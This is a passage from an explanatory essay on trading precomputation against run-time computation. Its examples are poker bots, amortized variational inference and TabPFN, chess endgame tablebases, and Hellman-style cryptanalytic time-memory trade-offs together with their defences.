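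That made the offline stage cheap. Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), and Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144. During play the program ran on two ordinary processors, with 28 cores in total according to Carnegie Mellon University, and used less than 128 GB of memory. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds, and a hand took about 20 seconds on average when Pluribus played copies of itself. If all 28 cores were busy throughout, Pluribus would have to play about 80,000 hands to do as much computing in play as it had done in advance, and its main match against professionals lasted 10,000 hands.

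Estimates of the computation used to prepare Libratus's strategy vary widely. *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, and Carnegie Mellon both give about 15 million core-hours, but slides for Brown's doctoral thesis give 3 million, at a cost of about $100,000. Even by the lower figure, Pluribus used less than half a percent as much. One reason is that Libratus always searched to the end of the hand. Searching that far would have taken too long in the early rounds, so Libratus needed a detailed precomputed strategy for them. Pluribus could stop its search partway, so it could begin searching earlier in the hand.

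### Search on four cores against two million core-hours

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes Modicum, a two-player program whose blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute. Modicum played Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, two champions of the annual competition that used no search. Baby Tartanian8's table had taken about 2 million core-hours to compute, and Slumbot's about 250,000.

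Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. Playing from its blueprint alone, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 and to Slumbot by 11. With search on four cores, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 (margin of error 5) and Slumbot by 11 (margin of error 9), so both wins were narrow but statistically significant.

About 20 seconds of search per hand therefore more than made up for a 2,900-fold difference in offline computation. Better methods may explain part of that difference, since the programs grouped hands differently. When Modicum searched but assumed that its opponent could continue in only one way, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10, so the result also depended on how it searched.

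Search is the better choice here under the break-even rule. Modicum uses 80 core-seconds per hand (20 seconds on four cores), so it would have to play about 90 million hands before it had used as much computation as Baby Tartanian8's table. If search during play had been banned, the large table would have been necessary from the first hand.

### Noam Brown's 100,000-fold claim

Brown, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, has made the much larger claim that letting a poker program search for several seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. The podcast notes in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* give a lower figure, 1,000 to 10,000 times, without tying it to a particular experiment.

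In his Stanford lecture, Brown cites his 2017 paper with Sandholm for the effect of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game". They measured exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly, in three simplified versions of hold'em. Two versions end after the first three shared cards (the flop), and the third continues to the fourth (the turn). Brown and Sandholm tested blueprints of different sizes, first alone and then with search once the shared cards were dealt. A blueprint's size here is the number of buckets for hands in the last round. The table gives results for the smallest and largest blueprints with the search method that usually did best, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

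| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop, few bet sizes | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Flop, more bet sizes | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In both flop games, adding search to the smallest blueprint lowered exploitability somewhat more than a hundredfold increase in buckets did. In the turn game, a hundredfold increase only halved exploitability, while search divided it by six. If each further hundredfold increase also halved it, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets. Brown's figure may come from such an extrapolation, but the measurements only cover increases of up to 100 times in the turn game and 150 times in the flop games.

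The extrapolation cannot go much further. The turn game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, which is 276,000 times the smallest number of buckets. A blueprint of that size would not group any hands together, so it would have none of the weakness that grouping causes. The real curve therefore has to fall faster than the extrapolated one somewhere before that point. A blueprint that started with 20,000 buckets could grow by a factor of only 2,800 before it reached the same limit. A ratio of 100,000 is thus possible for a very coarse blueprint in this game, but it does not hold for poker in general.

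Search can also make play worse. With 30,000 buckets in the larger flop game, a simple method that assumed the opponent had played according to the blueprint raised exploitability from 41 to 397. The same method had worked well with the smaller blueprints.

Brown's ratio looks far steeper than that of Jones, who found that ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search in Hex. Part of the difference comes from how a table improves as it grows. In all three poker games, search cut the smallest blueprint's exploitability by a factor of six to nine. But the increase in table size needed for the same improvement ranged from about 100-fold to possibly 180,000-fold, because a larger table helped much less in the turn game. Training a table on one bucket doesn't improve its strategy for another, so each finer distinction needs its own training. Training a neural network like those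 in Hex on one position can improve its play in many others.

The two ratios also measure different things. Jones compared multiples of training compute with multiples of search compute, and even his smallest search ran a network once. Brown compared a larger model with a search that replaced a table lookup, and a lookup takes almost no computation. If the lookups for one hand take ten microseconds on one core, twenty seconds of search on four cores is eight million times as much computation. At Jones's rate, that much search would be worth about 700,000 times the training, so by this rough estimate Brown's figure of 100,000 would not be unusually high.

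It is unknown whether the exchange rate between training and search is steeper in poker than in Hex. Brown and Sandholm compared only two levels of search, none and a full solution of the rest of the hand. Measuring an exchange rate like Jones's would require testing blueprints of many sizes, each with searches of many lengths.

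## Amortized inference: networks and people that reuse earlier inferences

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from Stockfish's searches and then judged new positions without searching. Statisticians make a similar exchange when they need to find causes instead of moves. Inference means working out the probable causes of an observation. Suppose a gauge in a storm drain shows a number, and a program has to estimate how deep the water is. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

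p(z | x) = p(x | z) · p(z) / p(x).

Here x is the reading and z is a possible depth. The prior p(z) is how common that depth is, and p(x | z) is how likely the reading is at that depth. The result is the posterior p(z | x), the probability of each depth given the reading.

The denominator, p(x), can be hard to compute because it sums the numerator over every possible cause. The sum is easy when there is only a single depth to estimate. But if the cause of an image is a set of 50 hidden numbers, each with just ten possible values, the sum has 10⁵⁰ terms, so programs have to approximate the posterior.

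In amortized inference, developers train one function that maps any observation to an answer, instead of having the program compute a new approximation for each observation. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described it as investing "computation upfront to support rapid online inference for a wide range of queries".

### The objective for one case and the shared encoder

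Variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior, picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Let λ stand for the settings that pick out one member q, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. For any q,

log p(x) = L(x, λ) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)), where L(x, λ) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z)].

E is the average over causes drawn from q. The KL term measures how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative and is zero when the two match. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, changing q to raise L lowers the KL term by the same amount. A program can calculate L without knowing the posterior.

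To solve one case afresh, the program adjusts λ step by step until L stops rising, which gives the best settings λ\* for that observation. Amortized inference replaces this with an encoder, a network f with weights φ that outputs λ = f(x; φ) in a single run. Training adjusts φ to make L as high as possible on average over all the training observations. The accuracy lost by sharing one function is the amortization gap:

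amortization gap = L(x, λ\*) − L(x, f(x; φ)).

Even the best member of the family may not match the posterior exactly. Optimisation within the family cannot remove this separate loss, called the approximation gap.

### How large the amortization gap is

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) was the first paper to separate the two gaps. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together: a decoder that describes how hidden causes produce an image, and an encoder that estimates those causes from the image. Cremer and colleagues trained such pairs on three sets of images, then optimised λ separately for each image and compared the result with the encoder's output. They measured the gaps in nats, where a gap of one nat lowers the estimate of an image's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

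| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (colour photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The photographs contained about four times as much data as the digits, but their amortization gap was 28 times as large. With a more flexible family of distributions, the approximation gap on the photographs fell to 1.60 nats while the amortization gap rose to 42.12, so most of the loss came from the encoder.

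Later papers summarise these results differently. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says both gaps contribute significantly to the loss, while *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes it mainly to amortization. The table supports the first reading for digits and the second for photographs.

A larger encoder narrows the gap. Increasing each layer from 200 to 500 units reduced it from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. When Cremer and colleagues paired an MNIST decoder with an encoder that had no hidden layers, the gap was 43 nats.

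These figures are for images the encoders had trained on. On new images the encoders did worse, and a larger one lost much of its advantage because it had overfitted the training set. *Amortized Inference Regularization* therefore recommends limiting the encoder's capacity so that it generalises better.

### A rare reading, and a few extra steps

Averages can hide a large gap on an unusual case. Suppose the correct posterior for the storm drain's depth is always a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Readings of 1, 2 and 3 give posteriors centred on 10, 20 and 30 cm. The gauge responds less near the top of the drain, so a reading of 9 means about 130 cm. The encoder was trained only on low readings and learned to multiply by ten. It is exactly right for 1, 2 and 3, but for 9 it gives 90 cm.

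For two bell curves of the same width, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared standard deviation. The gap at a reading of 9 is 40² / (2 × 10²) = 8 nats. If that reading occurs once in a thousand readings and the others are all familiar, the average gap is only 0.008 nats. Yet if the drain floods the street at 120 cm, the correct chance of a flood at that reading is 84%, while the encoder's answer gives about 0.1%.

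The program can improve the answer at run time by starting from the encoder's output and raising L for this one reading. This does not require knowing the correct depth, because the slope of L gives the direction to move. With a suitable step size, each step in this example halves the remaining distance, which divides the gap by four.

| Extra steps | Estimated depth | Amortization gap | Chance of more than 120 cm |
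|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 cm | 8 nats | 0.1% |
| 1 | 110 cm | 2 nats | 16% |
| 2 | 120 cm | 0.5 nats | 50% |
| 3 | 125 cm | 0.125 nats | 69% |
| Full optimisation | 130 cm | 0 | 84% |

The encoder's answer still helps, even when it is poor. From a typical depth of 20 cm, three steps would reach only 116 cm.

*A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes the same combination for real models: the encoder sets the starting values, and optimisation refines them for each case. Real models need far more steps than the storm drain. Cremer and colleagues started from the prior instead of the encoder's output, and their stopping rule required at least 1,000 steps per image. This took so much computation that they measured the gaps on only 1,000 images from each of the two simpler sets and 100 photographs.

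### People reuse earlier inferences

People also seem to reuse inferences. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point to a well-known picture of a Dalmatian among black blotches. Most people struggle to find the dog the first time, but recognise it immediately when they see the picture again.

Gershman and Goodman tested whether people reuse part of an earlier inference to answer a new question. They invented a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if their superior had defected and 0.3 if not. They recruited 146 people online, told them what some officers had done, and asked whether another officer had defected and how confident they were.

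Two of the six questions overlapped. The simpler one was about a middle-ranking officer, given what two subordinates had done. The target question was about the general, given the same two subordinates and a second middle-ranking officer. A person who had already judged the first middle-ranking officer could reuse that answer in judging the general. Half the participants saw the simpler question before the target question, and half saw it after.

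If people reuse their answer to a simpler question, any mistake in it should carry over to the next answer. Suppose that all the officers they hear about have defected. The correct answer to the simpler question is then 84%, which leads to 80% for the question about the general. Someone who answered 60% to the simpler question and reasoned correctly from there would answer 73% to the one about the general.

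Gershman and Goodman made this calculation for each participant and compared the prediction with the participant's actual answer. The correlation was 0.28 among people who had seen the simpler question first. Among the others it was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. By a standard test, a difference that large between groups of 73 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The paper labels the target question inconsistently, but the order was as described under either label. A control question with the same structure, but no simpler question leading up to it, showed no correlation in either group.

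In a second experiment, 134 people answered as fast as they could. Gershman and Goodman analysed the 103 who gave the more probable answer to the target. People who had seen the simpler question first answered the target faster than the control question, and by a larger margin than the other group. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence for reuse, but the effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers.

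*Remembrance of Inferences Past* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) reports three further experiments in which people answered two questions in a row about natural scenes, in one experiment under extra mental load. The wording of the first question affected answers to the second, but only when the two were related. The results suggest that people keep a summary of their earlier conclusion instead of all the possibilities they considered. A summary takes less memory, but it leaves out details that people might need to answer a slightly different question.

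### When a new question only resembles an old one

Reuse can cause errors when a question looks familiar but calls for a different answer. For example, a test might detect 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flag 9% of healthy people. On a hospital ward where half the patients have the disease, a positive result means a 91% chance of illness. In a screening programme where 1% have it, the same result means a 9% chance. A doctor who learned on the ward that patients who test positive are nearly always ill, and who reuses that conclusion in the screening programme, will greatly overestimate the chance of illness.

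In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) argues that reusing earlier inferences can explain several known biases in human judgement. One is base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how common something is. But other studies find the opposite error, in which people give too little weight to new evidence.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors by proposing that people learn an approximate function from questions to answers, much like an encoder, and that this function adapts to the questions they usually meet. If base rates have rarely made a difference, ignoring them loses little accuracy in familiar cases. Similarly, a person learns to discount evidence that has rarely been informative. In an experiment, changing the mix of questions could produce either error.

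### TabPFN: one network for new datasets

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied amortized inference to whole datasets. Their network, TabPFN, works on tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and one column holds the value to predict. Usually, a new model is trained for each table, often with many settings tried to find the best. TabPFN takes the whole table as input, including the rows where that value is missing, and predicts the missing values in a single run without changing its weights.

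To train TabPFN, the researchers generated about 100 million artificial datasets. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, fed random numbers through it and recorded some of the results as columns. The program then hid some of the answers, and TabPFN learned to predict them from the rest. The artificial datasets act as the prior, because they determine which patterns TabPFN treats as plausible. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors.

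Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with established methods on 57 real datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled scores so that the best result on each dataset was 1 and the worst was 0. The strongest single competitor was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On the 29 datasets that required sorting cases into categories, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings, in 2.8 seconds on average. CatBoost scored 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. AutoGluon, which tunes and combines several kinds of model, scored 0.914 in four hours.

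TabPFN was therefore about 5,000 times as fast as four hours of tuning, and more accurate. It ran on a graphics processor and the other methods did not, but Hollmann and colleagues found that the others would not have benefited from one. The comparison leaves out the two weeks spent training TabPFN. By the break-even rule, TabPFN recovers that time after 84 datasets that would each have taken four hours to tune, or after 672 if an hour on one graphics processor counts as much as an hour on the eight-core machine used for tuning.

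CatBoost can take less total time than TabPFN when someone will make many predictions from the same dataset. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, and CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. If a tuned CatBoost model is as fast as the default one, it saves enough time to make up for its four hours of tuning after about 72,000 predictions made one at a time.

### Larger tables and unfamiliar data

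Later versions handle larger datasets. The table below gives the sizes for which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports leading results. Prior Labs is the company that develops TabPFN, and some of Hollmann's co-authors work there.

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (Hollmann and colleagues) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
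| | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Prior Labs was more cautious when it released version 2.5. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model built for up to 50,000 rows, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the same limit.

TabPFN-3 can also store its intermediate results for a dataset. Building this cache for a million rows takes about 107 seconds, and the cache occupies about 7 GB for each of the eight runs the program averages by default. With the cache, a prediction takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds when the program handles 100 at a time. Prior Labs can also distil the model into a small network or a set of decision trees for one dataset, which makes predictions faster still but loses some accuracy.

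As with the storm-drain encoder, TabPFN's answers depend on its training data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates are closely tied to the artificial datasets used to train it. Hollmann and colleagues advised using CatBoost or similar methods for larger tables and for numerical predictions that change abruptly. Version 2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating values, which Prior Labs improved in version 3 by adding better examples of such patterns to the training data.

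TabPFN's developers reported the most favourable results. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion for medical data.

More computation at run time still improves TabPFN. When Hollmann and colleagues tuned and combined several TabPFN models for each dataset, the score rose from 0.939 to 0.971. Prior Labs sells a "Thinking" version of TabPFN-3 that does extra computation for each dataset. The company reports that on a public benchmark of 51 datasets, the ordinary version beat a newer version of AutoGluon, tuned for four hours, 56% of the time. It reports that the Thinking version won 69% of the time and took less than a tenth as long as AutoGluon. If the limit were a few seconds per dataset, there would still be time for a single run of TabPFN on a table of moderate size, but not for AutoGluon's four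 hours of tuning.

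## Lookup tables in chess endgames and codebreaking

TabPFN still runs a large network for each new dataset, while an endgame table in chess leaves almost no computation for run time. The table lists every position with up to a given number of pieces, kings included, and gives the result of each one if both sides play perfectly. A program that reaches such a position can play perfectly by looking up the positions it can move to and picking the best.

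Codebreakers can likewise either search for a key when a message arrives or store answers beforehand. They can also split the work between the two stages, and for some problems researchers have proved how much work preparation can save.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Some endgames contain forced wins more than 500 moves long, far too long for a program to find by searching forward during a game. Programmers find these wins by retrograde analysis, which starts from checkmate and works backwards.

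Take king and queen against king. Turning or reflecting the board does not change the result, so the program only needs to consider ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or 37,200 arrangements, each with White or Black to move. If White has the queen, the program works as follows:

1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
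2. It marks as won for White every position in which White can move to a position that is lost for Black.
3. It marks as lost for Black every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a win for White.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no new positions.

White can win from a position if at least one move leads to a win, while Black is lost only if every move leads to a loss. The round in which the program marks a position gives the number of moves to checkmate, which is never more than ten in this ending. Any position still unmarked when the program finishes is a draw.

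A capture leads to a position with one piece fewer, so programmers must finish the smaller tables first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but replaces a pawn with another piece. Lichess' *Op1* explains that eight-piece endings without pawns therefore come first, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six. Solving rook and three pawns against rook and one pawn requires tables for 175 eight-piece endings. A program that considered only promotions to a queen would need eight, but it would get some positions wrong.

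### The cost of one more piece

Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* gives exact counts of the legal positions, counting mirror images as one. The table lists his counts alongside the storage those positions take in Syzygy, a compressed format. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece Syzygy table in 2018. It was the first free table of that size, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

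| Pieces | Positions | Growth | Storage in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 340 times | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 times | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146 times | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 times | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38.2 quadrillion | 90 times | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

An eighth piece can stand on any of 57 empty squares and can be any of ten kinds (queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn, in either colour), which gives 57 × 10 = 570 possibilities. This counts each position six times, because any of the six pieces besides the kings could have been added last, so the number of positions grows by a factor of 570 / 6 = 95. The exact figure is 90, mainly because pawns cannot stand on the first or last rank.

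A table for the whole game would be impossibly large. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions, more than 10²⁸ times as many as the seven-piece table covers.

Storage also depends on what the table records. An earlier seven-piece table, computed on a supercomputer in Moscow, recorded the number of moves to checkmate and took up about 140 TB. Syzygy records the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, which is enough to win every won position and takes up less than a seventh of the space.

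Nobody will ever look up most seven-piece chess positions. Even at a billion different positions a day, players would need about 1,160 years to look up all of them.

### The unfinished eight-piece table

In 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can in principle build the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He did not expect anyone to finish the full set before the end of 2030. In the same discussion, Koistinen estimated that a machine with 150 disks of 24 TB each would need about three years to find White's wins alone, at five hours per table. De Man replied that five hours was far too optimistic, though he thought Koistinen had counted too many tables. Building the tables in memory would be faster but needs an unusual machine. In *Tablebase suggestion*, de Man estimated that the largest tables without pawns would need 37.2 TB or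 more of shared memory, at one byte per position.

Marc Bourzutschky found a way to solve only the eight-piece positions that players are likely to need. His tables, which Lichess put online in 2025, cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, so any move without a capture leads to another position in the same set. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. Bourzutschky could therefore solve these positions correctly without solving the other eight-piece endings.

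The set has about 500 trillion positions, or 1.3% of all those with eight pieces, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that come up in real games, so the hit rate h in the break-even rule is about one half. Coverage is this high because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns, and at least one pair often survives until few pieces remain. The files take up 63 TiB (about 69 TB), and Bourzutschky sent them from the United States to Europe on three hard drives.

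One of the positions is from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. According to Lichess, analysts needed about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move. FinalGen, a program from 2012, was the first to settle the question. The new table gives the answer immediately, while FinalGen has to solve each position from scratch and can handle only endings in which each side has exactly one piece besides king and pawns.

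### What a chess engine gains from the table

An engine can also consult the table before the game reaches the endgame. When a line in its search leads to a position with few enough pieces, the engine takes the exact result from the table and stops searching that line.

Endgame tables add little playing strength, and the gain has been shrinking. When Stockfish still evaluated positions with hand-written rules, its developers tested it with and without tables of up to six pieces. The tables added about 20 Elo when each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and about 11 Elo when each side had six times as long. Longer search partly made up for not having the tables.

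Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and the tables add much less. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a gain of 2.7 Elo for version 15. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski reports a gain of 1.8 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5, from a test of 38,184 games at the longer time limit. Another user pointed out that this test used six-piece tables, despite the title. An advantage of 1.8 Elo means scoring about 50.3% of the points instead of 50%.

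The network probably evaluates most of these endings well enough to win or draw them without lookup tables. Many games are also decided before so few pieces remain. The tests may have used different opening positions, so the comparison over time is rough.

Looking up a position also takes time. The testers kept the tables in memory because reading them from disk would have slowed the search. Lichess's server for the eight-piece positions has 128 GiB of memory, just enough for the indexes that locate each entry, so it often has to read the entry itself from disk.

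### Hellman's trade-off between memory and time

A chess endgame table stores a result for every position it covers, while codebreakers can store far fewer results and recompute the rest when they need them.

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and let f(x) be the result of encrypting one fixed message with key x, shortened if necessary to the length of a key. Computing f(x) from x takes one step. A codebreaker wants to find x from f(x). She can try every key, which takes up to N steps per search. Or she can compute f for all N keys beforehand and store the results in a table, which reduces each later search to one step but requires N entries.

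*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method between these extremes. The codebreaker picks a starting value and applies f to it, then to each result in turn, for t steps. She stores only the first and last values of this chain.

For example, let f(x) be the last two digits of x² + 1. Starting from 12, she gets

12 → 45 → 26 → 77 → 30

and stores 12 and 30. Later she needs a key that gives 26. She applies f to 26 and gets 77, then 30, which is a stored endpoint. She goes back to the start of that chain, 12, and recomputes it until she reaches 26. The value just before it, 45, is her answer.

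The key 5 also gives 26. If the real key was 5, she has found the wrong key and has to continue the search. Hellman showed that, with well-chosen tables, these false alarms increase the expected work by at most half.

Chains can also merge. Once two chains reach the same value, they continue through the same values, so the second covers nothing new after that point. A table with m chains of t steps covers about mt values. Another chain of t steps would hit those values about mt²/N times on average, so enlarging a table gains little once mt² reaches N. Hellman calculated that about 80% of the values in a table of that size are still distinct.

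Such a table covers only about mt/N, or 1/t, of the keys. The codebreaker therefore builds t tables, each with a slightly different version of f, such as one that rearranges the digits of the result. Chains in different tables then do not merge. Leaving out constant factors, the totals are:

- preparation: t tables of mt steps each, or mt² = N steps
- memory: t tables of m chains each, or M = mt
- time for each key: t steps in each of t tables, or T = t².

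It follows that

T × M² = t² × m²t² = (mt²)² = N².

If m and t both equal N^(1/3), then M and T both equal N^(2/3).

The method can fail because t tables do not cover every key, but using a few times as many tables makes failure unlikely. In a small test with 1,024 keys, Hellman's 20 tables, each with ten chains of ten steps, together covered 81% of the keys.

The Data Encryption Standard, the American government's cipher at the time, had 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. The table shows what each method would take.

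| Method | Preparation (steps) | Stored entries | Steps for each key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every key | none | none | up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Store every answer | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hellman, M = T | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Hellman, ten times the memory | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10⁹ |

When memory and time are equal, the codebreaker needs about 416,000 times fewer entries than a full table and steps per key than a full search. Using ten times the memory cuts the time by a factor of 100. Preparation takes the same amount of work everywhere on the curve, because the codebreaker has to run through about N keys however many entries she stores.

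By the break-even rule, the codebreaker's tables save as much computation as was used to prepare them after about two keys. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues needed about 510 million moves to reach the same point. The tables reach it sooner because running through all N keys takes only about twice as many steps as searching for one key, which takes N/2 steps on average.

Better trade-offs than Hellman's may exist. In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin built the chains in a way that halves the computation for each key, but this does not change how time scales with memory. According to *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025), the best proven lower bound on memory times time for inverting a general function is about N. With 1.7 × 10¹¹ entries, that bound would allow a method that takes as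 few as 416,000 steps per key, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none can exist.

### One preparation for many targets

Hellman's tables work against every user of a cipher who encrypts the same known message. In 2015 a team including Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger showed that similar sharing had weakened a common way of setting up secure internet connections.

In this method, called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers use a public prime number p and a public base g. Each computer picks a secret number x and sends the other the remainder of gˣ after division by p. Each then uses its own secret number and the remainder it received to compute the same key. An eavesdropper can try to get the key by finding x from one of the remainders, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. With p = 23 and g = 5, for instance, the secret number 6 gives 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves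 a remainder of 8. Recovering 6 from 8 is easy with such a small prime but extremely hard with a large one.

The best known method does most of its computation using only the prime p, before it needs data from any particular connection. For the relatively small primes that the team tested, this preparation took about a week per prime, and each connection then took about a minute. The preparation ran on thousands of processor cores, while the work for each connection ran on a single server, so the two steps differ even more in computation than in time.

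A week of preparation averages out to ten minutes per connection over 1,000 connections, or six seconds over 100,000. An attacker could spread the work this way because a great many websites used the same few primes. Finding a suitable prime takes some computation, so programmers had used standard ones to save their users the work.

### Larger keys and random salt

One defence against lookup tables is to use longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, N, and with it the preparation for Hellman's method. It also multiplies the memory and the time per key by about 1.6 (2 to the power 2/3). Hellman concluded that keys should have at least 128 bits, twice the 64 bits that then put a plain search out of reach. He allowed for the possibility of a better trade-off, in which memory and time would each be only √N, which is still 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key.

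The other defence is to add an unpredictable value to each input. Hellman suggested starting each message with a random "indicator" that changes how the rest is encrypted. Similarly, websites combine each password with a random value called a salt before hashing it, and store the salt with the hash.

The salt can be public. It makes a single search no harder, because an attacker who has seen it can still try every key in N steps. But k bits of salt give 2ᵏ different functions, and preparing for all of them takes 2ᵏ sets of tables and 2ᵏ × N steps. If memory and time are equal, each becomes (2ᵏ × N)^(2/3). For a 56-bit key with 28 bits of salt, each is 2⁵⁶, so the tables save no time over trying every key once the salt is known.

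Halderman and Heninger's recommendations use both defences. According to Baker's *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), they advised operators to switch to elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematical group, or use 2,048-bit primes. They advised operators who could do neither to generate a fresh prime, because an attacker's precomputation for the standard primes would be useless against it.

In Chess960, the players draw the starting arrangement of the pieces at random from 960 possibilities. The random start works like a salt in password hashing, making memorised openings of little use. Endgame tables are almost unaffected, because the random start has little influence on which positions are possible at the end. Kryukov found that 96.8% of the seven-piece positions in Chess960 can also occur in ordinary chess, and the rest differ only in the right to castle.

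### A proven limit on what preparation can save

There is a proven limit on how much preparation can help an attacker compute discrete logarithms with a generic algorithm. Such an algorithm can combine two elements of a group, but it treats the elements as meaningless labels. Without preparation, it needs about √N steps in a group of prime size N.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2018), in *The Discrete Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, added a preparation stage. The attacker may study the group for as long as she likes and store S bits of information about it. She then receives an element and has T steps to find its logarithm. If she succeeds with probability ε, then, up to logarithmic factors,

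S × T² ≥ ε × N.

They also proved a limit on the preparation time P. Up to a constant factor,

P × T + T² ≥ ε × N.

A known algorithm reaches the first limit, so no generic method can do much better. It builds chains somewhat like Hellman's, but it depends on paths merging, which wastes space in his tables. A fixed rule moves from each element to another by adding a known amount to its logarithm. In preparation, the attacker follows N^(1/3) chains of N^(1/3) steps from elements whose logarithms she knows, and stores the logarithm of each endpoint. She later applies the same rule to an unknown element. Her chains cover about one element in N^(1/3), so after roughly that many steps her path is likely to meet one of them and follow it to its endpoint. She then finds the unknown logarithm by subtracting the amounts added along her path from the endpoint's stored logarithm.

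In a group of 2²⁵⁶ elements, preparation reduces the later work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. The preparation itself takes about 2¹⁷¹ steps, far more than solving a single case without it, and requires about 2⁸⁵ bits of storage. If a rule limited the later work to 2⁶⁰ steps, an attacker could still succeed with about 2¹⁹⁶ steps of preparation and 2¹³⁶ bits of storage.

The proof of the storage limit uses the fact that nobody can compress random data. In the model, the labels of the group elements are random. If an algorithm could find logarithms with too little stored information and too few steps, someone could use it to reconstruct many of the labels from a description shorter than those labels, which is impossible.

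The limits do not apply to algorithms that exploit the specific form of the group's elements. The 2015 attack worked with ordinary whole numbers and used their prime factors. For a group of about 2⁵¹² elements, the generic method with equal storage and time would take about 2¹⁷¹ steps per target, but the attack took about a minute for 512-bit primes. For standard elliptic curves, the best known attacks are generic, so the limits describe what attackers can do at present, but they do not prove that a better method is impossible.

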